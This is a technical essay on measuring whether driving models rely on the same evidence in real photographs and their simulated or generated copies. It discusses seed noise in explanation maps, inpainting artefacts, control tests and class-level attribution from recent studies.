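Pooling reduces the noise less than you would expect from the number of pixels in each pooled cell. With a 28-by-28 search mask, like Fong and Vedaldi's, each pooled cell covers only about three mask cells, so it averages about three separate values rather than hundreds.

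### Reducing the noise or correcting for it

More seeds lower the floor, but only in proportion to their number. Safaei and colleagues report that one pixel-perturbation search takes about a second on one GPU. Their whole benchmark needs about 3,000 searches, which would take about 50 minutes per seed. Eight seeds would take nearly seven hours, and 80 would take almost three days. At the one minute per image that Chang and colleagues reported for FIDO, one seed would take about 50 hours, and 80 would take more than five months.

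A small trial can show how many seeds are enough. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025), which studies how changing the prompt at different stages of generation affects a diffusion model's images, ran 1,000 seeds, repeatedly drew smaller sets from them, and settled on 100 because more added little. The same procedure works for decisive maps, although the figure of 100 doesn't carry over. An analyst could run 80 seeds on a few matched pairs, draw subsets of different sizes, and find the size at which DFF stops falling.

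The analyst can measure the noise floor directly with a same-image reseeding baseline. This means explaining the photograph twice, with K new seeds each time, and computing the DFF between the two averaged maps. The expected value is 2σ_A²/K for the photograph and 2σ_B²/K for the synthetic image, and the average of the two equals the pair's noise floor.

A baseline from the photograph alone can be badly wrong. If the standard deviation across eight seeds is 0.1 on the photograph and 0.3 on the synthetic image, the photograph's baseline is 0.0025, while the pair's floor is 0.0125.

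Reruns can also test a pass threshold. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* estimates how often two explanations of the same query differ by more than a chosen amount. The equivalent for decisive maps would be the share of same-image reruns that fail the DFF threshold. If a fifth of them fail, one failed matched pair is weak evidence against the simulator.

Subtracting the estimated floor corrects the average distance. For example, a DFF of 0.03 with a floor of 0.01 leaves 0.02. Individual pairs remain uncertain because the noise in one pair can be well above or below its expected value. In the one-seed example, the noise contributes 0.08 on average. With normally distributed errors, the contribution in a single pair would typically differ from this average by about 0.007 if all 256 cells are independent, or by about 0.036 if neighbouring cells vary together so that the map behaves like ten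 independent blocks. Some corrected distances will be negative, and setting them to zero would push the average up again.

The variance estimate also needs enough runs. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026), which uses a randomised search to explain graph neural networks, notes that a standard deviation from three seeds indicates only the order of magnitude. For a single cell with normally distributed noise, a 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it with three runs, and from about two thirds to twice the estimate with eight. Averaging over many cells narrows the interval, but less if neighbouring cells vary together.

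The analyst can also avoid estimating the variance by splitting each image's seeds into two halves. For every cell, the analyst computes the difference between the two images separately in each half, then multiplies the two differences. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they average out and the expected product is (a − b)².

Using the same seeds on both images can cancel noise before it reaches the distance. If ρ is the correlation between the errors on the two images, the noise floor becomes

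(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / K.

If both sides share a seed and each has a standard deviation of 0.2, the floor falls from 0.08 to 0.04 when the correlation ρ is 0.5, and to zero when ρ is 1. But sharing a seed doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Two FIDO searches with the same seed start with the same random draws, but the model's gradients differ between the photograph and the rendering, so the masks soon diverge. If the two searches respond to the draws in opposite ways, ρ is negative and sharing a seed raises the floor.

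Shared seeds can also create false agreement. If both searches begin from the same random mask and stall early, both maps will resemble that mask and DFF will be low, whatever the model depends on. An analyst can check this by comparing maps from photographs of unrelated scenes, once with shared seeds and once with separate ones. If these maps are much more alike with shared seeds, they probably contain traces of the seed.

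Another option is to select a good seed instead of averaging. *CPathOGen* (2026) generates images of stained tissue with cells in requested positions, and some seeds produce closer matches to the request than others. It generates a fixed set of candidates and uses a separate cell-analysis program to choose the best match, without using the outputs or gradients of the model being probed.

In a driving study, researchers could similarly use a line detector to choose the infill that removes a lane edge most completely. Choosing the seed that changes the steering angle most would favour infills with disruptive artefacts. Even a choice that ignores the steering angle leaves noise, because each image still has only one map. The line detector may also work better on photographs than on renderings.

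### When several masks work

Averaging assumes that the runs are noisy versions of one map. This assumption fails when several distinct masks each change the output.

Suppose a steering model needs both lane edges to detect a bend. Replacing either edge changes the steering angle, and the sparsity penalty discourages the search from replacing the other as well. The search masks the left edge for half the seeds and the right edge for the other half, so the mean map is 0.5 on both. In the table, the edges have a brightness of 0.8 and the asphalt infill 0.3, and the model detects any edge with a brightness above 0.5.

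| Mask (left edge, right edge) | Brightness of left edge | Brightness of right edge | Does the angle change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Mean map: 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | No |

Each of the two masks works as a counterfactual, but their mean does not. Applying a cut-off to the mean doesn't solve the problem, because a cut-off just below 0.5 marks both edges, although replacing one is enough, and a cut-off just above 0.5 marks neither.

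Switching between masks also adds a lot of noise. A value that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the floor in these two cells is 0.5 with one seed and still 0.0625 with eight. For example, if the mask falls on the left edge with five of eight seeds for the photograph and three of eight for the synthetic image, the squared difference is 0.0625 in both cells.

More seeds would remove this noise, but not a difference in how often the search finds each mask. If the left edge has slightly higher contrast in the photograph and the right edge in the rendering, the search might choose the left edge in 80 per cent of runs on the photograph and 20 per cent on the rendering. The model needs both edges in both images, and either mask works in both, yet the squared difference in each of the two cells approaches 0.36 as the number of seeds grows. Subtracting the noise floor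 doesn't remove this difference, because it belongs to the term (a − b)².

Averaging can also hide a real difference. Suppose the model is more sensitive to faded lines in the rendering, so that every run there fades both edges by half and this is enough to change the angle. The mean map is again 0.5 on both edges, so its distance from the photograph's original mean map approaches zero, even though the changes that alter the output differ between the two domains.

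Ordinary image classifiers can have such alternatives too. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) gives an example in which a classifier's prediction changes from "blond" to "non-blond" when either the hair becomes darker or a beard appears. The average of these edits would be slightly darker hair and a faint beard, which might not change the prediction.

Keeping the individual masks reveals the problem, because the runs fall into separate groups. If the photograph and the synthetic image are well aligned, the analyst can also apply each mask found on the photograph to the synthetic image, fill it with the same infiller, and check whether the output changes there too. In the 80-to-20 example, every mask would work in both images, which would show that the large distance came from which masks the search tended to find.

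### What researchers have measured

Safaei and colleagues averaged over seeds in *Quantifying Fidelity* to reduce variance, but they don't report how much results varied between seeds or how DFF changes with the number of seeds. It is also unclear how many seeds they used. In the preprint, the equation for the averaged map uses K_cf for the number of seeds, and the list of symbols gives a default of 80 and refers to the algorithm. However, the algorithm uses K_cf = 80 for the number of optimisation steps. The follow-up studies also use 80 steps for steering, so 80 may never have been the number of seeds.

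This matters for the size of the noise floor. With the illustrative standard deviation of 0.2, 80 seeds would give a floor of 0.001, which is negligible next to the paper's 95th-percentile steering threshold of 0.087. Three seeds would give a floor of about 0.027, nearly a third of the threshold. (The comparison assumes that the maps keep their original scale from 0 to 1, which the paper doesn't confirm.)

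*Mechanism Parity* runs one search per image, which always starts from the unaltered image and makes no random choices. Repeating the search should therefore give the same map and a reseeding baseline of zero. But the map could still be arbitrary if a slightly different starting point would have produced another one. In that case, the small pixel differences between a photograph and its rendering could have the same effect as a change of seed in a randomized search.

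Safaei and colleagues tested the effect of the random seed by adding Gaussian noise to the starting image and running the search five times on each of six KITTI frames. They compared the pooled maps from different runs on the same frame.

| Frozen model | Mean cosine similarity | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| YOLOP, drivable area | 0.960 | 0.918 |
| YOLOP, lane lines | 0.968 | 0.928 |

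The maps are fairly stable, though cosine similarity overstates their stability. Decisive maps have no negative values, so even unrelated maps can have a high cosine similarity. Two maps filled with independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, but a rank correlation close to zero.

If each map is a fixed pattern plus independent noise, a cosine of 0.905 between the maps from two restarts means that noise makes up about 9.5 per cent of each map's mean squared value. The squared distance between the two maps would then be about 19 per cent of that value. Safaei and colleagues do not report DFF values for the restarts, so readers can't subtract this variation from the distances between matched pairs.

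The search itself is a likely cause of the lower stability for steering. In *C-DFF*, the median steering search ended far from its target, and a search that hasn't settled is more likely to depend on where it began. The researchers describe the lower stability as consistent with steering's weaker generators, but the restarts used only real photographs, so the quality of the generated images can't have affected them.

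The restart figures don't measure how much a mask-and-infill search would vary. All five starting images are noisy versions of the same photograph, with every object in place, whereas a FIDO search begins with about half the pixels replaced at random. The penalty on the size of the change also pulls every restart towards that photograph. The restarts involve no sampled masks and no infiller, so they miss the variation that arises when one run fills a lane edge with asphalt and another with shadow.

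The stability test by Lindl and colleagues is closer, because it uses random masks and inpainting. Their agreement scores correspond to average rank correlations of about 0.88 for plain LIME, 0.84 with LaMa and 0.69 with the older GAN. LaMa always produces the same infill for the same image and mask, so the test leaves out the random variation that a diffusion infiller could add.

The agreement score also varied between images, with a standard deviation across the 100 images of 0.080 for plain LIME, 0.109 for LaMa and 0.184 for the older GAN. If mask searches behave similarly, a single noise floor for a whole dataset would be too high for some matched pairs and too low for others, so the reseeding baseline should cover every pair whose DFF an analyst wants to interpret on its own.

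## How can infilling make two domains look different when the model treats them alike?

Averaging over seeds reduces random variation, but it can't remove an error that recurs in every run. An infiller that works well on photographs and badly on rendered images causes such an error, and DFF can then rise even though the model uses both scenes in the same way:

1. An inpainting network learns to fill holes from photographs.
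2. The explainer uses it on both images of a matched pair. The photograph gets a convincing infill, but the infill in the rendering has the wrong grain, colour or sharpness.
3. In the rendering, the frozen model reacts to the flawed infill as well as to the loss of the masked content.
4. The search therefore settles on a different mask for the rendering, and the two decisive maps disagree.

The table gives an example with invented numbers. Removing the road shifts the model's output by 0.3 in both domains, and the hedge has no influence in either. On the rendering, the infill artefact adds 0.2 whichever region the mask covers.

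| Region | Grid cells | True effect in both domains | Measured on photograph | Measured on rendering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 64 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hedge | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Suppose the search must shift the output by 0.15 while replacing as few cells as possible, and a region's effect is proportional to the share of it replaced. In the photograph, only the road has an effect, so the search replaces half of it, or 32 cells. In the rendering, replacing either 30 per cent of the road (about 19 cells) or 75 per cent of the hedge (12 cells) would be enough, so the search replaces the hedge cells.

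Averaged over many seeds, the photograph's map has 0.5 in every road cell, and the rendering's map has 0.75 in every hedge cell. DFF is (64 × 0.5² + 16 × 0.75²) / 256, or about 0.098. An engineer would conclude that the model had switched from the road to the hedge, although it uses the road in both images.

An artefact that is equally strong in both domains wouldn't cause this error, because both searches would select the hedge and produce the same wrong map. The risk for DFF depends on how much the infiller's flaws differ between the two domains.

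The usual stability checks don't detect the problem. A same-image reseeding baseline compares two maps of the same rendering, so both contain the artefact. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei et al.) mentions model randomisation, which tests whether a map changes when random weights replace the trained ones. This catches maps that don't depend on the model. A map distorted by bad infill would pass, because it still depends on how the trained weights make the model react to that infill.

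### When infill hides a real difference

The same artefact can also make two domains look more alike than they are. Suppose the model relies less on the road in the rendering than in the photograph, so removing the road shifts the output by 0.1 on the rendering and 0.3 on the photograph. An artefact that adds 0.2 on the rendering raises the measured effect there to 0.3, so the road looks equally important in both.

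An infiller can also hide a difference by putting the same content into both images. An infiller trained on road photographs may paint lane edges onto any road it fills. If the model uses lane edges in the photograph but not in the rendering, masking them has no effect in either image, because the infiller paints them back in the photograph and the model ignores them in the rendering. Both maps leave the lane edges unmarked, which is correct only for the rendering.

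Some researchers have built infillers to bring two domains closer together. *Domain Decluttering* (2020) describes a system that removes difficult regions from real photographs before estimating depth. The system is trained to produce infill that resembles synthetic images and improves the depth estimate. In a DFF comparison, such an infiller could remove part of the difference that the analyst wants to measure.

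### Edits that leak outside the mask

The formula for a trial image leaves every pixel with a mask value of 0 unchanged, but the raw output of an inpainter may change those pixels. Latent diffusion models, for example, compress the image with an autoencoder, edit the compressed version and decode all of it back into pixels. This process slightly alters even the unmasked pixels.

In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) tested how strongly a network can react to this change. They used a network trained to recognise generated images and varied the masked region and the background separately.

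| Image | Share labelled as generated |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 1% |
| Passed through the autoencoder, nothing masked | 91% |
| Inpainted, raw output | 89% |
| Raw output with the original content pasted into the mask | 88% |
| Raw output with the original background pasted around the mask | 11% |

The network reacted almost entirely to the background. A steering model would probably react less, because nobody trained it to look for such traces, but the experiment shows that a network can use the leaked signal.

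Leakage can leave a decisive map blank. In the invented example, if decoding alone shifts the output on the rendering by 0.15, an empty mask already reaches the target. The search would then not need to mark any region, and the photograph's map alone would make DFF 0.0625.

The size of the leak also depends on the images. In tests on photographs, Nebioglu and colleagues pasted the original background back, and the error in the image's frequency spectrum fell by a factor of up to 12 on indoor scenes but only 1.2 on portraits. The indoor scenes had smaller masks, so mask size doesn't explain the difference.

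Their explanation suggests that photographs and renderings would differ too. The autoencoder discards fine random noise from the camera's sensor, which a rendering lacks unless noise was simulated. The photograph might therefore change more than the rendering, and an analyst shouldn't assume that the artefact is always in the synthetic image.

Pasting the original pixels back wherever the mask is 0 removes the leak, but it leaves a border between original and generated pixels. *Order within Chaos* (2026) argues that inpainting artefacts are stronger inside the filled region and rise sharply at its border. The network in Nebioglu and colleagues' test hardly reacted to the border, but a steering model might, because a straight border across a road can look like a painted line.

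Colour shifts can make the seam more visible. *Towards Enhanced Image Inpainting* (2023) reports that autoencoders shift colours across broad areas, so the filled region may not match its surroundings. To correct this, it uses a decoder that receives the original unmasked pixels and learns to match them.

Thin masks are also hard to represent when an autoencoder shrinks the image. An autoencoder that shrinks an image eightfold in each direction represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels with a single cell, so a lane line two pixels wide covers only a quarter of a cell's width. In an example from *When Test-Time Guidance Is Enough* (2026), shrinking the mask to this coarser grid let the outline of a removed T-shirt leak into the infill. Enlarging the mask prevented this but slightly changed the pixels around the mask's edge.

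Blending the compressed images instead of the pixels also doesn't avoid leakage. *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) shows that the two kinds of blending aren't equivalent in general, because the decoder is nonlinear. The pasting has to happen after decoding.

### Does infill quality differ between photographs and renderings?

Infillers work less well on unfamiliar kinds of images. *Image Inpainting with External-internal Learning and Monochromic Bottleneck* (2021) reports a "huge performance drop" when networks trained on natural images fill images from other domains, such as textures. The effect depends on how far apart the domains are. On photographs of Paris, a baseline network scored 26.24 after training on photographs of places and 24.62 after training on textures (higher is better). On faces, the scores were closer, at 27.35 and 26.83. These networks are several years old, and the comparison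 doesn't include rendered road scenes.

Research on detecting generated images gives indirect evidence that photographs could be the harder domain to infill. *AEROBLADE* (2024) distinguishes real images from the output of latent diffusion models by an autoencoder's error in reconstructing them, though this error also varies with image complexity. *End4* (2025) cites a finding that diffusion models reproduce medium-scale detail in real images poorly.

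This evidence may not apply to Virtual KITTI 2, because a game engine's output differs from a diffusion model's. Reconstruction error also separates real from generated images less well as the generated images become more realistic, as Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*.

The mechanism is plausible, but its size in such comparisons is unknown because no study appears to have measured how the infill affects a frozen model on both images of a matched pair. *Quantifying Fidelity*, by Safaei and colleagues, is the one driving study with an infiller. It uses plausibility constraints but does not report testing whether infill quality differs between domains.

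In one of the paper's main results, the researchers adjusted a generator's settings to lower DFF, and for the steering model DFF fell by 0.064 on the held-out images. The generated images also became more similar to the photographs, gaining 0.208 on a similarity score from 0 to 1. If the infiller works better on images that resemble photographs, DFF could fall for that reason alone. The improvement may still be real, but the reported measurements don't separate the two explanations.

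### What happened when researchers swapped the inpainter

The closest test is in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026). They removed objects from photographs with Nano Banana 2, a diffusion-based image editor, and measured how much the descriptions by people and by 19 vision-language models changed. To check whether the choice of editor had influenced the results, they remade all 1,306 edited images using the same masks and MAT, an inpainting network trained adversarially like the GANs described earlier.

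The main findings held. The models still disagreed with people more often than people disagreed with one another about which object mattered most. They also gave more weight than people did to an object's size, central position and visual contrast, and less weight to whether it was a person.

This is good evidence that the general pattern doesn't depend on one editor, but weaker evidence about individual images. When Wen and colleagues also swapped the program that compares the descriptions, the objects' scores kept nearly the same order, with rank correlations of about 0.95. They give no such correlation for the inpainter swap, so individual scores could have changed considerably while the overall pattern stayed the same.

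They also report no new human descriptions for the MAT images, so the test seems to compare models that saw one set of edits with people who saw another. This mismatch could itself reduce agreement, which makes the persistent gap weaker evidence than if both had seen the same images.

Wen and colleagues examined changes outside the mask separately. They enlarged each mask slightly and measured how well the pixels beyond it matched the original, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the changes are smaller. PSNR correlated only weakly with the size of the removed object (−0.166). When they repeated their object-size analysis using PSNR instead of size, only one of the 19 models differed significantly from people, and its correlation was weaker than people's. Changes outside the mask therefore don't seem to explain why models depend more on object size than people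 do.

This analysis measures the leak but leaves it in the images. Pasting the original pixels back would remove it but would not always improve the result. In one of their scenes, the editor removed a television together with the pink light it cast on the wall. Restoring the wall would bring back the light, which is a clue that the television had been there. Shadows on a road pose the same problem. If the editor removes a parked car's shadow from the photograph but leaves it in the rendering, the two edits remove different evidence.

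The swap test also used only photographs. Two infillers could agree on photographs and share the same weakness on renderings.

Realistic infill isn't enough without a control. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed objects from 210 real road scenes and measured how a driving model's predicted path changed. They argue that because the infill is photorealistic, they can attribute these changes to the missing object, but they report no control test on unimportant regions. They also kept a second inpainting pipeline but didn't report how its results compared.

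In one scene, removing a tennis racket changed the path more than removing any other object. The model may have relied on the racket, but an artefact or randomness in the path predictions could also explain the result. Panda and colleagues also found that the part of the model that plots the path can turn tiny internal differences into large changes in the path, so even a barely visible artefact might alter it.

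### Controls for a matched comparison

The most direct control is a placebo, which extends the earlier test on plain asphalt to both images of a pair. The analyst chooses the patches before running the explainer and gives them the same size, shape and position in both images. After each infill, they record the absolute change in the model's output, so that shifts in opposite directions don't cancel. The test doesn't require a mask search, so it takes little compute.

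An average change of 0.01 on photographs and 0.12 on renderings would indicate a domain-dependent artefact. If both averages were 0.12, the maps would be unreliable, but the artefact would be less likely to explain the difference between them. Small changes in both domains would suggest that the infiller works on similar patches, though it might still fail on a more complex region.

The model may use a patch that looks irrelevant, so the analyst can check the patch by covering it with neighbouring pixels from the same image. If copied asphalt leaves the output unchanged but generated asphalt changes it, the infiller is the likely cause. Running the inpainter with an empty mask isolates leakage, since any change in the output must then come from re-rendering the image.

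Subtracting the placebo effect from every measurement assumes that the artefact is equally strong everywhere and simply adds to the effect of removal. In the invented example, the subtraction gives the true effect, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. But an infiller may fill in asphalt well and buildings badly, and a flaw near the lane edges may change the model's output more than the same flaw in the sky.

Crossing the infillers tests whether the mismatch between infiller and image causes the difference. The analyst trains one infilling network on photographs and another of the same design on renderings, then uses each to infill images from both domains. The table gives invented results for removing the road, first if the difference is an artefact and then if it is real.

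| Infiller trained on | Artefact: photograph | Artefact: rendering | Real difference: photograph | Real difference: rendering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Renderings | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If the difference is an artefact, it reverses when the infiller changes and disappears when each image gets the infiller from its own domain, whereas a real difference stays the same with either infiller. Using only each domain's own infiller would be less informative, because one might restore removed objects more often than the other. Both infillers should also be trained on scenes outside the test set. Otherwise, one might restore a lane edge because it has already seen that stretch of road.

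The analyst should then repeat the whole comparison with a second infiller with a different design and check whether the same matched pairs still have the highest DFF. If the ranking changes or the decisive regions move, the result depends on the infiller. Stable results are more convincing if the two infillers were trained on different kinds of images, since two networks trained on photographs may fail on renderings in the same way.

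Realism scores can help if the analyst reports them separately for each domain, comparing filled photographs with untouched photographs and filled renderings with untouched renderings. A pooled score could hide a failure in one domain, and comparing filled renderings with photographs would penalise them for being renderings.

The two domains should also have the same number of images and matching masks. In Nebioglu and colleagues' tests, the feature distance (FID) for raw inpainted images was 46.7 on portraits and 10.6 on indoor scenes, but the portrait set was less than half as large, and smaller samples tend to give higher distances. If renderings scored much worse under matched conditions, that would suggest an artefact, which the placebo test could then confirm.

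The simulator can also render the scene without the object, which shows how the model responds to a true removal. This check is difficult to do with photographs. If the true removal shifts the output by 0.3 and the infill shifts it by 0.5, the infill has added an error of 0.2 on the rendering.

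## Which objects in the scene account for the difference?

An engineer who finds a high DFF knows that the model relies on different evidence in a photograph and its simulated copy, but not whether to work on the road texture, the signs or the sky. The engineer can find out in two ways. The first is to label the regions of the finished decisive maps with scene classes. The second is to start with a list of named objects, remove them one at a time and measure how the output changes.

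### Labelling the map afterwards

Concept-Decisive Feature Fidelity (C-DFF), which Safaei and colleagues introduced in October 2026, labels the maps with a second network, the segmenter Mask2Former. It assigns each pixel to one of the 19 classes of the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, such as road, building, wall, pole, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain and sky. For one matched pair, the method works as follows:

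1. Compute a decisive map for each image. The study uses the pixel-perturbation explainer, but the later steps would work equally well with masks.
2. Segment each image separately and apply the frozen model's preprocessing to the labels, so that they line up with the map.
3. Reduce both to a grid of 16 by 16 cells. Each cell gets the average of the map values inside it, but only one label, taken from a single pixel.
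4. For each class k, compute the average evidence c_k = B_k / max(1, A_k), where A_k is the number of cells with that label and B_k is the sum of their map values. A class with no cells gets 0.
5. Subtract the photograph's value from the synthetic image's value: Δc_k = c_k(x_s) − c_k(x_r). A positive shift means that the class is more decisive in the synthetic image.
6. Average the squared shifts: C-DFF = (1/19) · Σ (Δc_k)².

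The table gives an invented example with three classes that cover the same number of cells in both images.

| Class | Cells | Average evidence, photograph | Average evidence, rendering | Shift | Change in total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −1.0 |
| Building | 40 | 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.02 | +0.8 |
| Traffic sign | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.1 |

With only these three classes, C-DFF is (0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.0025) / 3 = 0.001. The sign contributes 83 per cent of that sum, although it covers only 2 of the 142 cells. The road's total evidence changed ten times as much as the sign's. Dividing by area gives a class that covers two cells the same weight as one that covers a hundred. Without this division, large classes would usually come first because they collect a little evidence from many cells, and an engineer would rarely notice a change at a sign.

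Averaging by class also makes the comparison less sensitive to misalignment. If the simulator places a parked car one cell too far to the right, DFF rises, but C-DFF barely changes because the segmenter labels it as a car in both places.

For the same reason, C-DFF can't detect when a model's dependence moves between regions of the same class. Cityscapes has no separate class for lane markings, so they count as road. If a steering model switches from depending on the left lane edge to depending on the right one, or from the lane edges to a crack in the asphalt, C-DFF can stay at zero. Safaei and colleagues suggest monitoring critical concepts "such as road, lane, and sidewalk", but Cityscapes' 19 classes don't distinguish the lane from the road.

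### What shifted between KITTI and its clone

Safaei and colleagues averaged the shifts over matched pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. The three largest increases for each frozen model were:

| Frozen model | More decisive in the rendering |
|---|---|
| Steering | Terrain +0.0097, wall +0.0094, sky +0.0076 |
| YOLOP, drivable area | Car +0.0030, pole +0.0030, wall +0.0025 |
| YOLOP, lane lines | Wall +0.0020, sky +0.0018, pole +0.0007 |

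For steering, the largest drops in decisiveness were for traffic signs (−0.0090), trucks (−0.0062) and buildings (−0.0048). For the drivable area, the largest drops were for buildings, fences and trucks. For lane lines, they were for terrain, fences and traffic signs, though buildings also became less decisive.

These maps record changes in brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, so a shift of +0.0097 means the search changed the terrain's brightness more in the rendering than in the photograph, by about 1 per cent of the full range. The steering shifts are the largest, but they come from the least reliable searches, because the median steering run ended far from its target.

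The averages also combine how much evidence a class holds with how often it has a cell in the grid. Suppose terrain has an importance of 0.03 wherever it appears, but appears in 60 per cent of the photographs and 90 per cent of the renderings. The average shift is then 0.03 × 0.3 = +0.009, close to the reported value for steering, even though terrain is equally important in both domains when it is present.

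Labelling errors can also produce shifts between classes. Cityscapes separates terrain, such as grass, from vegetation, such as hedges. If the segmenter labels a verge as terrain in the photograph and as vegetation in the rendering, the evidence on that verge counts towards a different class in each image, even though its location is the same.

Wall is among the top three increases for all three models, and building decreases for all three. A labelling error could explain this pattern if Mask2Former mistook some rendered buildings for walls, because the models share the same images and labels. Wall would then rise from zero wherever the photograph had no wall, and building would fall if the mislabelled cells held most of its evidence. The published figures aren't enough to confirm or rule this out.

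Safaei and colleagues tested the effect of labelling errors on the synthetic images, where Virtual KITTI 2 supplies the true class of every pixel. They kept the decisive maps fixed and replaced the predicted labels with the true ones. For lane lines, C-DFF rose by about a tenth, from 0.0000228 to 0.0000252. The test covers only a subset of the held-out images, and they had to match the dataset's classes to the nearest Cityscapes ones and ignore the rest.

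A small change in C-DFF gives some confidence in the overall score, but less in the values for individual classes. The score adds up squared shifts, so it would stay the same if wall and building swapped their values. The photographs had no true labels to test against, so errors on them were not measured.

### Classes that fill only a few cells

A class that covers two cells, like the sign, has a much noisier average than one that covers a hundred, like the road. If each cell's value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 0.002 for the road and 0.014 for the sign. Subtracting one image's average from the other's increases these to about 0.003 and 0.020. Noise alone could produce a typical shift of 0.02 for the sign in a single pair, and C-DFF would square that shift and give it the same weight as the road's.

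Giving each cell a single label causes a second problem. The distant traffic sign from the earlier example measures 12 by 12 pixels and fills about 8 per cent of a cell, so the pixel that determines the label lands on the sign about 8 per cent of the time. The whole cell then counts as traffic sign, including the 92 per cent that is background. Otherwise, the sign gets an importance of zero and its evidence counts towards the sky or the building behind it.

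A slight misalignment can make the class disappear from one image of the pair. For example, if the sign stands three pixels further right in the rendering than in the photograph, a quarter of the hits in the photograph become misses in the rendering, and the sign seems to lose all its importance.

In a lane-line image pair from Safaei and colleagues' November 2026 paper, sidewalk, traffic sign, pole and road lost evidence in the generated image, while rider, building, terrain and sky gained it. Rider gained the most but covered only a few cells, and eight of the 19 classes had no cells. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from such small classes and advise giving weight to large ones, such as road and sky.

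An analyst could leave out any class with fewer than, say, ten cells in either image, or could average the evidence inside the segmenter's outline before pooling, so that the sign no longer shares its value with the background. Averaging would help less with the steering model, because preprocessing shrinks the 12-by-12 sign to about four pixels.

### A different pattern on generated images

The November paper repeats the analysis on 96 photographs, each paired with synthetic images from ten diffusion generators. On average, pole, terrain, traffic light and vegetation were less decisive in the generated images than in the photographs, and the 95 per cent intervals for these shifts exclude zero. Sky, building and fence were more decisive on average, but their intervals include zero, so the direction of these shifts is uncertain.

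Safaei and colleagues computed the intervals by repeatedly resampling the photographs, keeping each one's ten generated partners together. This is better than treating the 960 generated images as independent. The intervals are probably still too narrow, because all 96 photographs come from three videos and frames from one video resemble each other. Even if nothing had shifted, we would expect about one of the 19 classes to have a 95 per cent interval that excludes zero by chance.

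Two of the four clearer results concern traffic lights and poles, which are small or thin. An interval that excludes zero doesn't rule out a consistent labelling problem. If the generators often draw thin poles so faintly that the segmenter misses them, the pole class will lose importance in nearly every pair. That would be a useful finding about the generators, but the remedy would be to make them draw poles more clearly.

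The results for terrain and building differ between the two papers, and so do several parts of the method.

| | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Up for steering, down for lane lines | Down, interval excludes zero |
| Building | Down for all three models | Up, interval includes zero |
| Synthetic images | Game-engine clones | Images from ten diffusion generators |
| Virtual KITTI scenes | 18 and 20 | 1, 2 and 6 |
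| Altered image used for the map | End of the search | Smallest change that moved the output far enough |
| Averages | Separate for each model | Not broken down by model |

The disagreement over building is weak because the November interval also includes a decrease. For terrain, the November result agrees with the October lane-line result and conflicts only with the October steering result.

Differences between the scenes may explain some of the conflict. The October paper describes its average shifts as held-out results, so they probably come from scenes 18 and 20, the forest road and the highway. The November photographs come from the urban area and the two intersections. Terrain beside a forest road is a wide verge next to the lane, but in a town it may be a strip of grass behind parked cars.

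The generators' training may also have contributed. The training objective for the three concept-guided generators penalized evidence in the sky, vegetation, buildings and terrain, and Safaei and colleagues acknowledge that these generators' shifts partly reflect that objective. The penalty fits the decreases in terrain and vegetation but not the increases in sky and building. The other seven generators had no such penalty.

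Applying the November procedure to the game-engine clones of the same 96 photographs would narrow down the cause. If terrain became more decisive in the clones, the generators would probably be the reason for the November decrease. If it became less decisive there too, the scenes or the new way of choosing the altered image would be more likely causes.

### Removing one named object at a time

A labelled map shows where the explainer found evidence, but not how the output would change if a particular object were absent. Several recent studies test this directly by outlining known objects instead of searching for a mask, replacing those objects by inpainting, and recording the change in the output. Each study works within a single domain.

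Panda and colleagues built Counter-nuScenes (July 2026) from 210 front-camera photographs of traffic in Boston and Singapore, choosing the frame with the most detected objects in each scene. They outlined each object and removed it with an image editor, which gave 3,062 altered images. The driving model, Alpamayo 1, predicts several possible paths for the car. The researchers averaged these paths before and after each removal and measured the mean distance between the two average paths.

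| Class | Objects | Mean change in path | Share with the largest effect in their scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 19.1% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 7.9% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 5.0% |

Larger objects tended to have larger effects. The most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second most influential covered 13,932. The infill may explain part of this, because a larger hole needs more generated content, which leaves more room for artefacts. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, since removing traffic lights changed the path more than removing cars did. Removing a red light also changed the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one, although the researchers could determine the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights.

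The rankings of individual objects were unstable. Panda and colleagues ran the model with three seeds, and only 39.7 per cent of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there in all three runs. With about 15 objects per scene, roughly 4 per cent would stay by chance. The rankings therefore contain some information, but not enough to identify the decisive object in a single scene with confidence.

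Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely depends on a single object. But random variation in the predicted paths could produce the same instability, and they don't report how far the average path moves between seeds on an unaltered image. They also found that 49.3 per cent of removals brought the model's best path closer to the real car's path. They take this as a sign that the model responds to the scene as a whole, but random changes in the path would give a similar figure.

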